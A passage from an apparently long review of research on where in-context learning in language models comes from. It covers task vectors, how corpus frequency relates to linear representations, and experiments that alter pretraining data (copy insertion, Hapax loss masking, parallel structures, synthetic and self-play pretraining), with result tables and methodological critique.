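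With few rare tasks, the models treated every sequence as a mixture of known tasks. With many, they also learned to predict new tasks from statistics of the context, such as how often each number had come up. Their activations on new tasks were then nearly orthogonal to the vectors of the three common tasks. This is weak evidence on its own, because most directions in a space of 128 dimensions are nearly orthogonal to any given plane. So the researchers searched for a small subspace, outside the one the task vectors span, that the models needed for new tasks. They then suppressed each subspace in turn. These figures give the share of the benefit of context that the models lost, in per cent:

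| Data | Task-vector subspace, common tasks | Task-vector subspace, new tasks | Other subspace, common tasks | Other subspace, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 |
| Regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 |

Values over 100 mean the model did worse than it would have without any context. Suppressing these directions hardly affected performance on the common tasks. This is more informative than the large losses on new tasks, which were expected because the search was for directions that matter for tasks outside the common three. The same model can thus do both task recognition and task learning, in Pan and colleagues' terms, using different parts of its activations.

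Yan and colleagues found that the switch to task learning depends on the amount of data per task, not on the model's capacity. Adding rare tasks leaves fewer sequences for each one. When the researchers kept the number of sequences per rare task constant, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Making the model wider delayed the switch but did not prevent it.

This does not necessarily contradict the capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues propose, because the experiments cover different ranges. Yan and colleagues used at most 1,024 rare tasks, well below the estimated upper threshold of 5,000 to 7,000 chains. Their result fits the race at the lower threshold, where a model that sees each task more often can memorise it sooner.

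### Where the account breaks down

The formula for mixing task vectors assumes that a model can summarise the context compactly. For dice, the model needs only to know how many times each face has come up. Yan and colleagues built a counterexample from balanced brackets, such as "(()())". Each task is a particular string of 20 brackets, and a sequence contains those brackets in order, scattered among random digits. Whether a closing bracket is possible depends on brackets that may be much earlier in the sequence.

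A small transformer learned this task almost perfectly, but its activations never settled into one state per task, so it had no task vectors as Yan and colleagues define them. At positions where a bracket had to match a distant one, the string and its last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations. The model tracked the full series of brackets so far, not just how many were still open.

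The account did hold for Markov chains in which the next state depends on up to ten previous states, so it fails only when there is no limit to how far back the relevant information can be. Computer code and nested clauses also contain long-range dependencies. Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural data allow a compact summary.

They also looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and made unfamiliar versions by changing the input word or the answer in an unnatural way. With more examples of an ordinary task, the activations in the middle layers moved towards that task's vector. On the unfamiliar versions, the activations stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. Gemma-3-4B was the only exception.

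In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95. This looks like a Bayesian update, but the researchers couldn't calculate the true probabilities for comparison. They also didn't intervene on any pretrained models, so the evidence that models use this geometry comes only from small models. The low overlap on unfamiliar tasks could partly reflect the strange words rather than a separate way of learning.

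### How often must a fact appear?

*Distinct mechanisms* and the dice experiments count how often a model sees each task. In real text, one can count how often the two halves of a fact appear together. *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, by Merullo and colleagues, compares such counts with the way models represent relations like country to capital. A relation has a linear representation if a single map

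$$o \approx W s + b$$

turns the activation for any subject $s$ into one that yields the right object $o$. The same $W$ and $b$ have to turn France into Paris and Japan into Tokyo.

The researchers fitted such maps for 25 factual relations in GPT-J, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, using eight examples of each relation in few-shot prompts. They then used the maps to edit the models' activations. For example, they changed the activation for Miles Davis to make the model answer that he played the guitar. A relation's score is the share of such edits that worked.

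The average score exceeded 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,100 times for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that passed this threshold early in training usually had good linear representations by then, so the number of co-occurrences mattered more than the length of training. The scores were more closely correlated with how often subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with how often either occurred alone (0.66 for subjects and 0.59 for objects).

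These are correlations across 25 relations, and common relations may also be more regular or easier to learn. The thresholds are averages for whole relations, so they don't mean a model needs 1,100 mentions of Paris and France to link the two. Three models are also too few to show whether larger ones generally need fewer repetitions.

A linear representation differs from a task vector because it is a map that describes how the model gets from each subject to its object, not what makes the model apply the relation. The map is closer to decoding than to encoding, in Han and colleagues' terms. The two are probably connected, because few-shot accuracy generally rose with the quality of the map. But a model can learn a relation from examples without a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy from five examples, although only 44% of the edits worked for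 that relation and its stars and constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues' results support a link between term frequency and how a model stores facts, but they don't show that frequent terms produce task vectors. A direct test would be to extract a task vector for each of the 25 relations at successive stages of OLMo's training and check whether the vectors start to work at the same thresholds. Even then, showing that frequency is the cause would require changing how often the pairs occur in the training text.

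## What happens when the pretraining data are changed to test an explanation?

Timing alone can't show whether induction heads cause few-shot learning. Researchers can test this by changing a language model's pretraining data and training it again. Retraining takes so much compute that they are limited to fairly small models, and a change to the data usually alters several things at once.

### Adding practice at copying

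If repetition in text builds induction heads, and induction heads produce few-shot learning, then adding repetition should improve few-shot learning. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz tested this by mixing short copied passages into the Pile. Each passage consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens in the original or reverse order. The chance of inserting a passage before a natural sequence started at 50% and fell steadily, so the models saw roughly one passage for every four natural sequences. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

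On 14 standard benchmarks, the copied passages made almost no difference. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text alone averaged 24.2%, and the best model trained with copied passages averaged 24.3%. But these benchmarks are a poor test of in-context learning for models this weak. The natural-text model did no better with three examples (24.2%) than with one (24.3%).

Nineteen word tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, are a better test. These are the average accuracies with ten examples, in per cent:

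| Model size | Natural text only | Copied passages | Reversed passages | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5B | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 1B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

The largest natural-text model had the highest accuracy and gained the most from added examples, rising from 9.8% with one example to 20.0% with ten. The model trained with copied passages rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. Training with copied passages didn't help even when the answer was in the prompt: on picking the first of three words, that model scored 52.4% and the natural-text model 69.4%.

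The passages replaced natural text because the amount of compute was fixed. Models of every size trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text, which may explain their lower few-shot accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that copying practice is harmful, but it is evidence against the idea that adding repetition to the data reliably improves few-shot learning. Natural text may already contain enough repetition, since Aoyama and colleagues found that nearly half the tokens in a context of this length are repeats.

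### A mechanism can be present without being needed

Sabry and Belz report that copied passages reliably increased induction-head activity, but their measurements support this only for the two smaller model sizes. In those models, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier and in slightly more layers. At 1 billion weights the pattern reversed, with induction activity in 12 layers of the natural-text model and 6 layers of the model trained with copied passages.

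A head may score high on repeated random tokens even if the model doesn't need it for few-shot tasks. To test whether the models needed such heads, the researchers set the output of the strongest induction head in each layer to zero and measured accuracy on the word tasks. In the largest models, accuracy fell by 19.5% of its original value after training on natural text alone, by 14.5% with copied passages added, by 12.9% with reversed ones and by 8.7% with both. Removing random heads lowered it by at most 4%. The natural-text model also had the largest drop at the other two sizes.

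Sabry and Belz suggest that training a model early on copying produces several heads that can substitute for one another, whereas training on natural text makes the model rely on a few. If so, the smaller drops in accuracy may only mean that the remaining heads compensated for those removed. The measurements are also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%.

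If few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt argue, strengthening induction heads shouldn't help much. The results on the word tasks fit that prediction. But removing the induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, and Sabry and Belz didn't check whether some of the induction heads also carried function vectors.

### Removing the reward for copying

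Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, left the text unchanged and instead ignored the model's loss on every token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", for example, the second "cat" and the second "sat" stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. They call the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

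The researchers had first tried to suppress induction heads directly, which worked less well than removing the reward for copying. When they penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they kept resetting the induction heads of a small model, it formed three times as many as usual.

One experiment compared two models with 1 billion weights, trained on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. One was trained normally and the other with Hapax, which ignored 31.7% of the tokens. By the end of training, Hapax had reduced accuracy at copying random sequences by 66%. A control showed that the effect depended on which tokens were ignored, not just how many. After 5,000 steps, copying accuracy was 93.7% with normal training, 93.5% when training ignored the same number of tokens at random, and 13.3% with Hapax. In the normal model,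 12 of the 128 attention heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the Hapax model.

The main test was on 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the query. This table gives the accuracy with five examples, in per cent, and includes one task that does require extraction:

| Task | Normal training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
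| Pick the first of three words (extraction) | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Sentiment of a review | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Average of all 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |

The Hapax model lost most of its ability to copy but did about as well as the normal model on abstractive tasks overall. In the sentiment task, however, the right label usually appears in the examples, so a model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The normal model then averaged 15.1% and the Hapax model 22.1%.

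This second comparison, in which the answer is never among the examples, favours Hapax unfairly. On a task with two labels, every example then has the wrong label for the query, and the normal model scored only 2.7% on sentiment because it followed the examples. Hapax has an advantage because its training teaches it to avoid repeating itself, as well as removing the reward for copying. When a word recurs, only continuations that differ from the earlier ones still count in training. Six of Hapax's ten strongest prefix-matching heads made the copied token less likely.

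Tasks with many possible answers, such as capitals, past tenses and plurals, are better evidence because the answer is seldom in the examples. The Hapax model did better on all three, possibly because each remaining token counted for nearly 1.5 times as much in the average loss, which trained the model more on tokens that can't be predicted by copying. The control with randomly ignored tokens ran for only the first quarter of training, so it doesn't show whether this is the reason.

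Function vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and removing them hurt performance more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores, as Yin and Steinhardt's account of fully trained models predicts. But the result counts against their conjecture that induction heads help function vector heads form, at least if this requires many strong induction heads to form first. The Hapax model still had one strong prefix-matching head and several weak ones, so a little induction may be enough. The main comparison also uses only one run of each kind, though two further pairs of runs and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

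The experiment doesn't test whether clustered text is necessary, because repeated words were still in the input and could help the model with every prediction that counted.

Hapax also helps explain why the two measures of in-context learning disagree, by showing that the usual one, the token-loss difference, mostly tracks copying. This measure got worse as the Hapax model trained, even though the model was learning abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it using only tokens that copying can't predict, the normal model's sudden early rise disappeared and the two models scored about the same.

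### Phrases that follow the same template

Text also contains phrases that resemble each other without matching word for word. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, call two phrases a parallel structure if they occur in the same context and follow the same template. In their example, a report on infant deaths contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013", which are a little like two worked examples of one task.

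To detect such pairs automatically, they use the idea that learning one phrase should help a model predict the other. They take a small GPT-2 model and train it for one step to predict the last token of the earlier phrase. If $p_0$ is the probability that the model gave to the later phrase's last token before this step, and $p_1$ is the probability it gives afterwards, the strength of the parallel structure is

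$$\alpha = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

For example, if the step raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.12, the strength is about 0.18. Testing every pair separately would take too long, so each training step used 128 earlier phrases at a time. The approximate scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact ones.

They then replaced the last token of the highest-scoring later phrases with a random token and continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the damaged text. For comparison, they made the same number of replacements elsewhere. They tested the models on nine tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, in percentage points above chance:

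| What the random tokens replaced | All nine tasks | Copying task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| Randomly chosen tokens | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, except in parallel structures | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Parallel structures, except repeated phrases | 28.6 | 13.1 |
| All parallel structures | 24.3 | 13.1 |

Across all four models, Chen and colleagues report that damaging parallel structures lowered accuracy by 51.1% of its original value, compared with 1.5% for random tokens. The drop was still 37.9% when they left repeated phrases intact, so repetition explains only part of the effect. Damaging other tokens that are easier to predict from the whole context than from the last few words lowered accuracy by 17.5%. Similarity between phrases therefore seems to matter more than dependence on distant text.

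Copying got worse even when the repeated phrases were left intact. A model may learn from many kinds of parallel structure to continue a passage the way an earlier one continued, and copying may rely on this general ability.

The models still had the skills that the tasks require. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 128 examples, those trained on data with damaged parallel structures did about as well as those trained on randomly damaged data. Damaging parallel structures mainly weakened the models' ability to pick up a task from a prompt.

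The main weakness of the experiment is that it started with models that were already trained. The random tokens appeared exactly where an earlier phrase would normally help predict the next token, so the models learned that such help is unreliable. Chen and colleagues did this deliberately, because skipping those tokens would have left the existing ability in place. The result is therefore good evidence about what can destroy in-context learning, but weaker evidence about what creates it. The effect was also smaller in larger models, with average scores falling by 71% in the smallest model and 38% in the largest.

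A broad version of the data-distribution explanation predicted this outcome. In that version, in-context learning comes from similar patterns recurring close together, whether or not the words are the same. The outcome also fits Xie and colleagues' theory, which relies on the coherence of documents. The experiment doesn't test the task-vector explanation, because Chen and colleagues didn't look inside the models.

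Their findings are compatible with those of Şahin and colleagues, since Hapax ignores only exact repeats. A model trained with it still gets credit for predicting "2013" after "in" when the earlier phrase had "2015". Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that ignores a pair of tokens if both merely resemble those of an earlier pair. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, about half that of the normal model. We would expect this if parallel structures are important, but the stricter version ignored more than half of all tokens, so the model also had less to learn from.

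### Synthetic data before natural text

Another approach is to train a model briefly on artificial data and then on ordinary text. If in-context learning depends on general skills, such as finding the relevant earlier token, a model could learn them before it is trained on any words.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, changed the pretraining data for models with 160 million weights. Some models first trained on 33 million tokens of matching brackets, and others on 164 million tokens from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. All the models then trained on 10 billion tokens of web text.

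After training on either kind of artificial data, the models learned to complete a repeated word sooner, even counting the extra training. They did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list sooner. One model that had trained on cellular automata learned to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, while its counterparts had not by the end of training. No model learned to copy a longer string.

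There were only four random starting points, and chance has a large effect on when such abilities appear. Baherwani and colleagues also compared Pythia models trained from ten different starting points at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 million weights or more learned to do so, but at very different times. This variation is also a reason for caution about any experiment that compares single training runs.

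The likely bottleneck is learning where to attend. Baherwani and colleagues took a Pythia model just before an ability appeared and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns they would have at the next checkpoint. This restored most of the missing performance. Matching brackets also requires a model to find relevant earlier tokens, so training on brackets could make such attention patterns easier to learn. Theories of how induction heads form predict this benefit.

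Term frequency can't explain why the abilities appear earlier, because the artificial data contain no words. For the cellular automata, the researchers also reset the token embeddings before training on text. However, artificial data improved the models' predictions of text in general, so the abilities may appear earlier only because the models learn faster overall. In addition, completing a repeated word tests copying rather than few-shot learning.

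### Training without any natural text

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers together from random weights, with no natural text in the training data. The generator writes short computer programs, and the learner is trained to predict the bytes that those programs output. The generator's reward is highest when an output would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. The generator gets little reward for output that is noise or that the learner can already predict. The researchers used natural text and DNA only to choose settings such as the learning rate.

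The learners had fewer than 25 million weights, but they could infer tasks from examples. With enough examples, they almost always succeeded at reversing a string, tracking a stack of items and recalling which item was paired with another. They also improved at finding the larger, the smaller or the sum of two numbers. On sums, a learner first output common bytes, then copied earlier ones. It began to get the lower half of the answer's binary digits right after about four examples, and the upper half after eight.

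In-context learning therefore doesn't require natural language or frequent exposure to the words of a particular task. But the programs' output could have included sums and reversed strings, so the model may have been recognising these tasks rather than learning them from scratch.

The choice of programs made a large difference. A model trained on programs drawn at random from the same language showed little in-context learning. A model trained on artificial grammars recalled pairs well but did much worse on the other tasks. Cowsik and colleagues found that the generator produced programs for Fibonacci and geometric sequences within a few hundred rounds, whereas 164 million random programs included none for either.

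This fits Raventós and colleagues' finding that models need many different tasks to learn a general procedure. But self-play also changes how repetitive the data are and when the learner sees each kind of sequence, so the comparison doesn't show that diversity was the cause. In another experiment, which didn't test in-context learning, Cowsik and colleagues trained new models on fixed collections of program output. Models predicted text, sound and images better when their collections included output from later generators' programs, so the data were useful even when they no longer adapted to the learner.

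### What would it take to change term frequency alone?

None of these five studies changes word frequency alone. Sabry and Belz inserted tokens drawn evenly from most of the vocabulary, which made rare tokens more common but also added repetition. Chen and colleagues' random replacements changed word counts and also damaged the text. Hapax keeps the counts the same but changes which occurrences the model learns to predict. The earlier experiments that altered the frequency of facts or country names also changed which documents or passages the model read.

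One way to isolate the effect of frequency would be to invent a second symbol for a number such as 24 and replace every 24 with it in a random three quarters of the documents that mention 24. The original symbol would then appear about a quarter as often. Each document would keep its subject, wording and pattern of repetition.

Researchers could then compare this model with one trained on the original text, using few-shot prompts that contain the original symbol. If accuracy fell on multiplication by 24 but not on tasks that pair 24 with an arbitrary label, frequency would affect what the model can recall or calculate, not its ability to learn from examples. If accuracy fell on both, rare tokens would also be harder to learn about in context. The model might learn that the two symbols mean the same thing, which would hide part of the effect. A small drop would therefore be harder to interpret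 than a large one.
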